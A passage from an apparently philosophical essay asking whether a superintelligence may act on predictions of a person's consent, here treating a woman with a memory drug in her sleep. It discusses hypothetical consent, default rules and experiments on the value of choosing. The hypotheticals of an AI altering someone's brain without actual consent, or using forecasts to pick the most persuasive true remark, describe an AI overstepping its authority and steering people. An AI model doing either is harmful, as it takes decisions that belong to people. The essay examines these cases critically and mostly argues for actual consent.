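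Mara could feel the same way about her memory. Many people who have given up smoking are proud of it, and they would be less proud if someone had removed the craving overnight, even if that person had correctly predicted that they would agree to it. But hardly anyone wants their printer's margins to express who they are. Representative value depends on the person and the subject, and some people may see a slightly better memory as more like the margins.

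Choice also has symbolic value where people expect adults to decide for themselves. There, a woman whose parents pick her husband may feel demeaned even if they pick well, because it implies that she isn't competent to choose. This is the easiest of Scanlon's values for a defender of prediction to address. Mara's parents would be using their own judgment, while the superintelligence copies hers, so its choice hardly implies that her judgment is bad. And if it treats everyone this way, it singles nobody out as incompetent. It would be demeaning, though, if the superintelligence asked most people to choose and predicted the choices of only those it considered slow.

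### What hypothetical consent can do

Saying that Mara would have agreed appeals to hypothetical consent, the consent a person would have given if asked. Many philosophers distrust it. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares it to offering a thirsty person water that would have been there under other conditions, or claiming a medal for a race one would have won. Consent is a power that has its usual effect only when someone uses it.

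Hypothetical consent can also look redundant. Suppose an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion, and her doctors say she would have agreed to it. She would have agreed because she wants to live, but then that wish seems to justify the transfusion by itself, and her hypothetical agreement adds nothing. In the same way, if Mara would say yes because a better memory would help her at work, the superintelligence might as well treat her for that reason. That would be ordinary paternalism, and it would not require predicting her answer.

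Enoch thinks this objection fails in some cases. The patient might have agreed out of fear of death, obedience to doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. Her doctors don't need to know which, because for their purposes it matters only that she would have agreed. He also imagines a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions. Neither patient has consented, and both would benefit equally, but treating one is surely morally different from treating the other. The natural way to describe the difference is that only the first patient would have agreed.

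Enoch then asks what actual consent is for and distinguishes two concerns. One is non-alienation, which means people's lives should fit their deepest commitments. The other is sovereignty, which means some matters are theirs to decide.

He illustrates non-alienation with a patient who would refuse the transfusion out of a fear of needles. If this man wishes he didn't have the fear, treating him while he is unconscious doesn't go against anything he stands for. Treating the Christian Scientist does go against something she stands for, because she identifies with her refusal, even if he feels just as strongly about his.

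Sovereignty can matter even when no deep commitment is at stake. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt at dinner. He has no deep attachment to salt, but it's his dinner, so she should pass it if he insists. His actual decision is the one that counts, even if he would have decided differently under other conditions.

Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty. If he is right, a perfect forecast of Mara's considered answer could ensure that the treatment suits who she is, provided her considered yes reflects what she most deeply cares about, but it couldn't make the decision hers.

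But the daughter defies an actual request, while Mara has requested nothing and gets just what she would have chosen. It isn't obvious that this offends her sovereignty. A better comparison is in one of Enoch's footnotes, which credits it to the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague who is away would gladly lend a book if someone asked, but would resent finding that someone had taken it. The borrower correctly predicts that she would say yes, but she still has a complaint, because she was willing to lend the book and nobody gave her the chance to.

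A defender could answer that the resentment is predictable too. The superintelligence could skip the question only for people who wouldn't mind, and if Mara is one of them, she will wake up on Tuesday, find out what happened and shrug. For small things this seems good enough. Enoch mentions Tom Dougherty's example of gently touching a sleeping passenger to wake them at the last stop.

It is less convincing for larger intrusions on the body. Enoch says that when someone has refused sex, the fact that they would have agreed under other conditions cannot make it permissible. Even when no one has refused, his example of an exception is one partner in a long relationship waking the other with a sexual touch. That couple has years of actual consent to rely on, much like the couple in the restaurant. The superintelligence has no such history with Mara, so it would be using a forecast of her consent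 to justify relying on forecasts of her consent.

Enoch leaves open whether sovereignty matters in itself or only because people who lose it usually end up living against their own commitments. If it matters only for the second reason, perfect prediction removes the problem, and Mara has lost nothing if she doesn't mind. If it matters in itself, the superintelligence has taken a decision that belonged to her, even if she doesn't mind.

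Mara's old remark that she would never alter her brain makes the treatment harder to defend. The superintelligence could argue that she was thinking of surgery, and that it knows what she meant. Enoch discusses a composer whose score seems to contain a slip. Correcting it may respect the composer's authority over the music, but not if she is there insisting that the note is right. An editor who finds the slip after the composer's death has to guess what she intended, but the superintelligence can ask Mara, who may still mean what she said.

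But asking isn't always kinder. Another of Enoch's footnotes describes a patient who deeply wants a transfusion but believes that her religion forbids her to consent to one, though not to receive it. If the doctors ask, she will have to refuse. Enoch isn't sure what they should do. A default might give someone like her what she wants without asking her to consent.

### Votes and vows

Some acts, such as voting, happen only if someone does them. A ballot is a small share of the power to remove a government, whereas a survey only measures what people want. Doerfler treated an election as a survey when he suggested adding the predicted input of people who stay home on election day. Even a perfect predictor, which would account for people who would have changed their minds in the voting booth, would only make that survey more accurate. Sunstein's examples fit this distinction, since he would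 register citizens to vote by default, which gives them the power, but wouldn't register them as Democrats.

Marriage is a clearer case. Suppose Mara and her boyfriend would each accept if the other proposed, and the registry office, knowing this, marries them on Monday unless one of them objects. They might get the tax status of a married couple, but they haven't promised each other anything. J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that someone who says "I do" at a wedding is taking part in a marriage, not reporting on one. Even a perfect prediction of what the couple would have said can't replace their saying it. If it could, Mara might already be married to a stranger she would have accepted had they met.

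The law can create a status without a ceremony. Some countries give couples who have lived together long enough many of the rights of spouses. But those rules rely on years in which both people actually kept living together.

Changing one's name falls somewhere in between. Sunstein observes that for some or many women who change their names when they marry, the change is a kind of celebration. If a state could perfectly predict which brides would change their names and updated their records for them, every name would be correct, but some brides would feel they had missed part of celebrating their marriage.

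Enhancement mostly differs from a vow or an advance directive because a drug improves memory chemically, whoever decided to give it. A vaccine likewise fully protects a baby who never agreed to it. So this argument shows that the enhancement would be something that happened to Mara rather than something she did, but not that predicted consent would leave her any less enhanced. That difference matters if she would have taken the drug as part of a commitment, such as retraining as a doctor at fifty.

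### When there may be nothing to predict

All of this assumes that Mara already has a preference about memory drugs. Like the people who considered the poetry reading, she may not have one until she thinks about it. If deliberating creates the preference, there seems to be no preference for an earlier forecast to describe.

This doesn't follow. Even if nobody has ever multiplied two particular twenty-digit numbers, their product is already settled, and a computer can predict what a careful person would get. Similarly, the superintelligence could predict what Mara would conclude after a week of thought, even if she has no preference at the start. It would be predicting how she is disposed to think, and she already has that disposition.

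But a week of deliberation, unlike a multiplication, can go different ways. Mara might first talk to her sister, who distrusts doctors, or first read an article by someone who loves the drug. She might get the question on a good morning or after a bad night. Suppose the superintelligence runs through a hundred realistic versions of the week. There is a stable answer to predict if she says yes in all of them, but not if she says yes in 60 and no in 40.

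These numbers look like those for the 100 people with identical records, but each of those people had an answer that the records didn't show. Here the superintelligence has all the information, and there is no single answer to find. It could correctly predict a yes for Monday morning and a no for Thursday night, and it would decide the result by picking one of these occasions.

The superintelligence would have the same influence if it asked Mara, since it would still have to choose a day, but she would then have done the thinking herself. She would know that she said yes because she keeps forgetting her students' names, so when she retires from teaching she can ask herself whether she still wants the drug. If she had just woken up with a better memory, she would not have that reason. The superintelligence could send her a summary of the reasons she would have had, but she would need to consider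 whether she agreed with them, and she should have done that deliberating before she was given the drug.

A forecast detailed enough to cover a whole week of Mara's life might contain something that deliberates. If so, someone very like Mara has considered the question and decided. But that wouldn't help Mara herself, who is asleep and hasn't done so, and whose brain the superintelligence is about to change.

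### What people pay to keep control

These arguments suggest reasons to value making a decision oneself, apart from getting the right result. Economists have tried to measure how much people value this. People usually want control because they expect to choose better than someone else would, so an experiment has to remove that motive or subtract its effect.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) separates people's preference for control from their confidence in their own ability. In the experiment, described in a 2012 working paper, students at the University of Delaware saw each question of a coming quiz for 15 seconds, along with the questions for an anonymous partner. They estimated how likely they and their partner were to answer their respective questions correctly. Each student then made ten choices between a bet that paid $20 if the student got a certain question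 right and a bet that paid $20 if the partner got a different question right.

Suppose a student gives herself a 60% chance and her partner a 65% chance. By her own estimate, a bet on herself is worth $12 on average and a bet on him is worth $13, so she gives up an average of $1 by betting on herself. In the published results, participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of decisions. Given their beliefs, they would have done so in 56.4% if they were trying only to maximize their earnings. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control, or $0.62 to $1.19 according to the working paper.

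Owens and colleagues compared people's choices with those people's own estimates, so overconfidence can't explain the gap. Knowing less about the partner doesn't seem to explain it either, since giving participants more information about him made little difference. But the students were paying to have their income depend on their own performance in a quiz, not to make a decision for themselves, so the control they paid for differs from the kind Mara would lose.

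In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it. They compared the terms on which people would give up this right with how the same people valued the money at stake. People held on to the right even when keeping it cost them money. But the choice of project also affected other people's pay, so some participants may have wanted power over others as much as independence.

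The experiment most like the perfect-predictor case is *Choosing (Not) to Choose*, by Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026). Each of the 1,422 participants first made ten choices between two lotteries. One lottery always paid 600 points with a 25% chance and 1,600 points with a 75% chance. The other paid either 600 points or a larger prize, with equal chances, and the researchers varied the larger prize until the person liked both lotteries equally. Participants then chose, at various prices, whether to pick between these two equally liked lotteries themselves or let a stranger pick for them. The stranger earned a fixed fee and had nothing to gain from either choice.

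The stranger couldn't get it wrong, because the participant had no preference between the lotteries. Like Mara, participants had nothing to lose by letting someone else choose, except the choosing. The results were:

| What people would pay for | Share of participants | Average price, as a share of the lottery's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| To choose for themselves | 53.8% | 14% |
| Nothing either way | 19.1% | 0% |
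| To have the stranger choose | 27.1% | 9% |

Across all participants, people valued choosing for themselves at an average of 67 points, or 5% of what the lottery was worth. The researchers also checked whether people were indifferent between the two lotteries. Of the 743 participants who ended up choosing for themselves, 49.3% took one and 50.7% took the other. People who trusted others less didn't value choosing more, so they probably weren't just suspicious of the stranger.

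In a further experiment with 195 people, a coin toss replaced the stranger, and the average price fell from 67 points to 33. People in the main experiment were apparently paying partly to avoid having another person decide for them. A superintelligence differs from both a stranger and a coin, and Freundt and colleagues note that some people might mind a machine deciding for them even more than a person doing so. People may also want less than full control. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites research in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted much better than they did, unless they could adjust the result slightly.

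These findings make it hard to claim that *v* is always zero. They also support Sunstein, because *v* was negative for more than a quarter of people, who would have been worse off by their own standards if made to choose. But the 5% can't be used to price Mara's decision, because the average participant was paying less than seven pence to choose between two gambles. When Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment with higher stakes at a Swiss university, the average price was about 0.22 francs and the median was zero. People might value control over their own minds at far more than 5%, or might find the idea of putting a price on it absurd.

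People may also pay to avoid the coin toss because they dislike adding another random step to a gamble, a motive that has little to do with autonomy. Freundt and colleagues can't rule this out as a partial explanation. The amount a person would pay was also unrelated to their answers on standard questionnaires about how much freedom and control they feel they have.

Even a perfect measurement of how much people want to choose would not show how much choosing is worth. They might want to choose out of pride or habit, or they might want it too little. Enoch argues in a 2020 article that an autonomous life is, other things being equal, better because it is autonomous. If he is right, someone who happily let a machine run her whole life would lose something of value, even if an experiment showed that she was willing to pay for the arrangement.

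The experiments also don't test the situation a default creates, in which nobody asks the person first. Freundt and colleagues point out that they observed people only when they had the option to delegate, and that some might have been happier if nobody had ever raised the question. This may be true of Mara too. But the participants who paid to have a stranger choose had all decided to leave the choice to someone else. If the superintelligence treats Mara because it predicts that she would rather not be bothered, she hasn't made even that decision.

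## Acting on a superintelligence's prediction about enhancement

A real forecast about Mara would be imperfect, and a superintelligence could do other things with it besides treating her in her sleep. Suppose it predicts a 95% chance that she would say yes to the memory drug after a week with the facts. Suppose also that its estimates are well calibrated, so that of every 100 people with this forecast, 95 would say yes and five would say no.

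The superintelligence could withhold the forecast and ask her. It could show her the forecast as advice, or fill in her answer and wait for her to confirm it. It could also announce that treatment will start on a certain date unless she objects, or treat her immediately.

| Use of the forecast | Who decides | What her silence means | Who is responsible | How a mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
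| Sealed | Mara | No answer, so no drug | Mara for her choice, the superintelligence for the facts it gave her | Her answer differs from the forecast |
| Shown as advice | Mara, under some influence | No answer, so no drug | Mara, and the superintelligence for its advice | Her answer differs, unless the forecast swayed her |
| Filled in for her to confirm | Mara, if she reads it | No answer, so no drug | Mara on paper, though the superintelligence wrote the answer | She corrects it |
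| Carried out after a notice period | The superintelligence, unless she objects | Yes | The superintelligence | She objects in time or complains later |
| Carried out at once | The superintelligence | Nothing, because nobody asked | The superintelligence | She complains later |

### Asking her with the forecast in hand

A sealed forecast doesn't help Mara, but it lets the superintelligence check its method, which might later help someone like S, who can't answer. However, the superintelligence can't forget its prediction. If it knows that Mara would accept an offer that mentions her memory and decline one that mentions her brain, it chooses her answer when it chooses the wording. So someone should settle the wording and date of the offer before any system makes a forecast.

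Showing Mara the forecast is more useful and more dangerous. Earp and colleagues report two worries about medical predictors that apply here. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues think families facing a painful choice may find it hard to resist a direct, numerical answer. Rahimzadeh thinks relatives who disagree with the prediction may feel they have to prove their case. Mara would be in the odd position of having to defend her own answer against a forecast of it.

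It would help if she answered before seeing the forecast. A mismatch would then give her a reason to think again, and her uninfluenced answer would already be on record. She would probably also learn more from the evidence behind the forecast than from a percentage. A tool like the one Marchegiani proposes could show her the old remark about never altering her brain, with its date, and she could say whether she still means it.

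The third use comes from medicine, where Ballantyne and Style suggested that a predictor could "auto-fill" a person's advance directive, which the person could still approve or edit. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Beyond presumed autonomy*, propose something similar, but the person first formally consents to the predictor and later checks that the resulting living will fits their values. They think handing decisions over to a predictor completely and without checks would be "AI paternalism".

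Pre-filling the form seems sensible for a directive, because a directive may have to cover many situations the person has never thought about, and the alternative is probably no directive at all. But Funer and Hempeler note that campaigns for this kind of planning have suffered from shallow reflection as well as low uptake. A pre-filled form might improve uptake while making the reflection shallower. Mara has only one question to answer, so pre-filling the form would save her almost no work.

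### An experiment on when an AI should ask

A pre-filled answer protects Mara only if she reads it. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how well people check what an AI drafts for them. In the study, 450 people in the United States used an AI agent that spoke for them in a group chat, either with colleagues about work or with relatives about a family trip. The colleagues and relatives were also AI and mostly followed a script. Participants had supplied real facts about themselves, including some they didn't want the others to know.

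One version of the agent needed approval for every message, and another never asked for it. A third sent most messages without approval but asked for it when a separate model detected sensitive information. The researchers also varied how much of the personal information the agent could see.

When the agent could see everything, people felt more in control and trusted it more if it asked for approval only at risky moments than if it asked every time. The estimated difference in how in control they felt was 0.48 points on the rating scale (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests for approval tire people and push responsibility onto them.

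People whose agent asked only at risky moments also seemed better at noticing leaks. In that group, 68% recognized that the agent had revealed something they wanted to keep private, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who approved none. But these percentages appear to come from about 50 people per group, so the difference between 68% and 62% is about three people and could easily be chance.

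The 62% is more worrying than the difference. Everyone in that group had to approve each message before it went out, and 38% still didn't realize what it gave away. If the five people in 100 who would refuse the drug were equally careless, about two of them would confirm a yes they didn't mean. People are probably more careful with decisions about their own brains, but a click on "confirm" is still weak evidence that someone has decided anything.

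Asking only at risky moments also requires the system to recognize them. The detector raised three false alarms in 2,250 messages, but it missed 61 messages with sensitive information, about 16% of those it should have caught. People who experienced a missed warning trusted the agent less. A superintelligence should be far better at detection, but it would still be safer to decide beforehand that anything entering a person's brain counts as risky than to let the superintelligence predict which intrusions Mara would mind.

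Hospitals face a similar problem with AI systems that write up medical visits. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance, found that such notes generally count as drafts until a clinician reviews them. One English hospital assures patients in a leaflet that clinicians will "always review the notes", and this arrangement also shifts liability for errors onto the clinicians. Under guidance in Manitoba, the notes should carry a label naming the system that generated them.

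If Mara confirms a pre-filled yes to enhancement, the superintelligence could point to her signature if something goes wrong. That would be fair only if she had read the form, and the superintelligence is in a good position to know whether she did. It could instead fill in her medical history and leave the yes or no blank.

### Treating a predicted no differently from a predicted yes

An asymmetric rule could let the superintelligence leave Mara untreated because it predicts she would refuse the drug, but require her actual consent, not just a predicted yes, before treating her. The rule would then require an answer the person has actually given, which Funer and Hempeler value in a directive, but only for the act that changes her brain.

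One objection is that leaving Mara unenhanced is also a default, and it has drawbacks. Suppose a share *i* of people ignore whatever the superintelligence sends them. Counting silence as yes gives 5*i* people in every 100 a drug they would have refused, while counting it as no means 95*i* miss a drug they would have wanted. The asymmetric rule therefore makes 19 people miss out for every person it protects, whatever *i* is.

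If only outcomes matter, the rule makes sense only if unwanted treatment is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times as bad as missing out, where *p* is the accuracy of the prediction. That threshold is 19 times at 95% accuracy and 99 times at 99%. With perfect predictions, the rule would protect nobody from an unwanted outcome. As predictions improve, its defenders therefore have to rely more on the idea that the decision belongs to Mara.

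But the two kinds of mistake may last for very different lengths of time. Suppose the enhancement is irreversible and would affect her for 40 years, or 480 months. If the superintelligence takes a month to get her attention, she misses one month of benefit, whereas if it enhances her against her will, she lives with an unwanted enhancement for all 480. Counting each month equally, unwanted treatment is 480 times as bad, far above the required 19.

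The comparison reverses for a drug that wears off within a day of her asking to stop. Someone who didn't want it could be rid of it the day after she found out, while someone who wanted it but overlooked the offer for a month would lose a month of its benefits. So the outcome-based case for the rule is strong for irreversible enhancements and weak for easily reversible ones. It is also weaker when the chance expires, for example if the enhancement works only before age forty. In that case, the superintelligence should try much harder to reach her, which it can surely do if it can predict what she would think after a week of reading.

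### Offers that nobody makes

Mistakes are harder to notice under the other half of the rule. If the superintelligence expects each of 100 people to refuse, again with 95% confidence, about five of them would have accepted. If it leaves them all alone by never mentioning the drug, those five may never learn that it exists. Nobody discovers the mistake, because people can't contradict a forecast about an offer they haven't received. Mara could be one of the five, wrongly expected to refuse because of a remark she made when she was thinking of surgery.

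Something like this could happen in medicine. *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for advance care planning*, a review of the research, found that most of the tools it covered help identify patients who might benefit from such planning. This is a good use of prediction because it leads to a conversation with the patient, but a patient the tool overlooks may not get that conversation.

So a predicted no can justify leaving Mara untreated, and perhaps not pestering her, but it can't justify keeping the drug a secret. The superintelligence could publish a list of everything it offers, and could also offer the drug to a random sample of the people it expects to refuse. If it asks 100 and about five accept, the forecasts are fine. If 20 accept, it should ask everyone else. Offering the drug to a sample is much less objectionable than giving people the opposite of their predicted default,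 because those who don't want it lose only the time it takes to say no.

If Mara actually says no and doesn't want to hear about it again, the superintelligence should stop asking, however likely it thinks she is to change her mind. She could choose a date after which it may ask again.

### Enhancements that might increase autonomy

A harder objection is that the drug might make Mara better at running her own life. Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) argue in *Autonomy and Enhancement* that most theories of autonomy agree on the importance of the ability to reason, which includes drawing valid conclusions, understanding one's situation and examining claims critically. Deception and brainwashing reduce people's autonomy largely by interfering with these abilities. A drug that improves these abilities should therefore usually increase autonomy, as education does.

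Schaefer and colleagues' evidence includes follow-ups to an experiment by Solomon Asch, in which people gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone else had. In the follow-ups, more intelligent participants conformed less. This is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that making someone more intelligent would make them more independent. Schaefer and colleagues know of no similar studies on deception, and they accept that some people may already deliberate too much.

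Suppose they are right about the drug. Treating Mara without asking would take one decision away from her but might make thousands of later decisions more fully her own. Wouldn't someone who cares about autonomy accept that trade?

Schaefer and colleagues say that when people have less autonomy, the solution is generally to help them decide rather than decide for them, and they want the public to take up enhancement voluntarily. They do defend enhancing embryos without consent. They consider the objection that nobody may violate a person's autonomy in order to promote it, just as nobody may lie to a person to make them better at spotting lies. They answer that an embryo has no autonomy yet, and that its parents have to decide without its input whatever they do. That answer doesn't apply to Mara, who is already autonomous and can speak for herself.

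*Enhancement, Autonomy, and the Limits of Beneficence* (2026) replies that even for future children, such changes may promote well-being but can't make anyone more autonomous, and that making them violates the child's autonomy. The claim that they can't make anyone more autonomous seems too strong. If a drug lets Mara follow an argument she would otherwise lose track of, it surely helps her govern her own life. But being better able to make decisions afterward wouldn't make the decision to take the drug hers.

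Perhaps the enhanced Mara should judge, since she would reason better, but an enhancement that changes her values could itself cause her to approve of it. A temporary drug that leaves her values alone avoids this problem. She could try it for a month and then decide, but she would still have to consent to the trial. Other philosophers who are relaxed about enhancement also make consent a condition. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* quotes DeGrazia's view that changing someone's "core" traits isn't obviously a problem "if a person autonomously consents".

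### Nudging people toward enhancement

In *Ethical Transhumanism*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, Robinson (2021) thinks that waiting for people to ask for enhancement isn't neutral. She assumes that safe enhancements are coming and worries that people will reject them out of fear, disgust or habit. Mistrust of new treatments tends to hurt vulnerable people most. She points to contraception, which many British family doctors were once reluctant to prescribe because the women who wanted it weren't ill. Making it part of general medicine improved access, though imperfectly.

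She opposes forcing anyone and proposes "a nudge in support of their preferences, but not a push". In one of her examples, which involves no pressure at all, most men in a private poll in Saudi Arabia said women should be free to work but believed most other men disagreed. After the researchers reported the real result, the number of women at work began to rise. A superintelligence could correct a similar mistake for Mara if, say, she wrongly believes that all her colleagues would despise her for taking the drug.

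Robinson's main model is organ donation in England, where public campaigns prepared people for a switch to presumed consent. She defends the switch on the grounds that the public had an interest in more donors and that people who hadn't registered were mostly inattentive, not opposed. She also allows that informed consent can sometimes be tacit, which would support treating Mara after a notice period.

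But the analogy is weak where it matters most for Mara, because donors give up organs after death to save other people, while she would have to live with the drug and would get most of the benefit herself. And if she has been silent because she wasn't paying attention, the superintelligence can get her attention.

Robinson is right that under the asymmetric rule, people who already like technology will say yes early, and others may fall behind because they never seriously considered the offer. Truthful campaigns and easy access through ordinary doctors would reduce this problem without treating anyone's silence as consent.

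### Being free to steer

Yudkowsky has nearly the opposite worry in *Free to Optimize*, an essay about help from minds much stronger than ours. In his example, an AI predicts that someone will earn $999,750. To make sure she has at least $1,000,000, it gives her $250 and leaves. On one view, she made 99.975% of the money herself, but on another, her effort made no difference, because the AI would have given her the whole million if it had predicted that she would do nothing.

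An AI that gave her a flat $1,000,000, whatever she was going to earn, would help her more and interfere less. Every dollar she earned would then be extra. Yudkowsky thinks people reasonably want not to be "optimized too hard" by someone else, even when the other person means well and the result is good.

This example counts less clearly against acting on Mara's predicted yes than it first appears to. The AI in the example will reach its target whatever the person does. A superintelligence that follows Mara's predicted answer has no such target, and would leave her alone if she were the kind of person who would refuse. The outcome therefore still depends on what she is like, even though she never gets to decide.

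The essay is more troubling for the uses that looked safe. Suppose the superintelligence's goal is to have Mara enhanced, and it uses its forecast to find the gentlest true remark that will get her to agree. She reads everything, thinks for a week and sincerely says yes. But if she had been more stubborn, it would have found a more persuasive remark. Her decision made no more difference to the outcome than the effort that earned the $999,750, and a consent form wouldn't show this. The same could happen with Robinson's nudges if their designer can predict how each one will affect each person.

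Yudkowsky's tentative solution is for the AI to give people a world with better, fixed rules that they can understand and use for their own purposes. People would treat these rules as they treat gravity when they build an airplane, learning how it works and designing for it rather than praying for an exception.

For Mara, the rule might be that any adult can have the drug by asking, that everyone gets the same description of it, and that no one is given it without consent. The superintelligence then wouldn't choose which day she decides or which remark she hears first. A standard description might not mention the fact that matters most to her, that the drug doesn't involve surgery, but she could ask, and the superintelligence could answer her question. Yudkowsky offers his solution as a minimum that any other should match, and it would be a good minimum here.

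### May Mara forbid the prediction?

Mara might object to the forecast itself, whatever anyone does with it. Earp and colleagues think that patients should be able to refuse a medical predictor, and that it should use each type of data only with their explicit consent.

With a superintelligence, it's less clear what she would be forbidding. She could ban it from using her records, but it could still make a rougher forecast from her age and job. Banning it from storing a forecast, telling anyone about it or acting on it seems reasonable. But she probably can't ban it from expecting anything of her while they talk, any more than she could ban an old friend from doing so, because choosing words carefully means guessing how the listener will take them.

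The right response depends on why she minds the forecast. If she is afraid that her employer will see it, the model could run on her own device, as Earp and colleagues suggest for patients. That would not help someone who simply hates being predictable. If a sufficiently detailed forecast would contain something that thinks and worries as she does, she has a much stronger reason than privacy to forbid it.

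The superintelligence has to ask her whether it may make the prediction, rather than predict her answer. Until she answers, it should do without a detailed forecast. Under the asymmetric rule, she would lose little by this, because it would need her actual consent anyway. She would mainly lose warnings, such as a forecast that she would regret the drug.

A ban on predictions would harm her more if she were ever in S's position, unconscious and with a family that couldn't agree. She might want to forbid predictions about enhancement but allow them in emergencies, so the superintelligence should ask her about the two separately while she can still answer.
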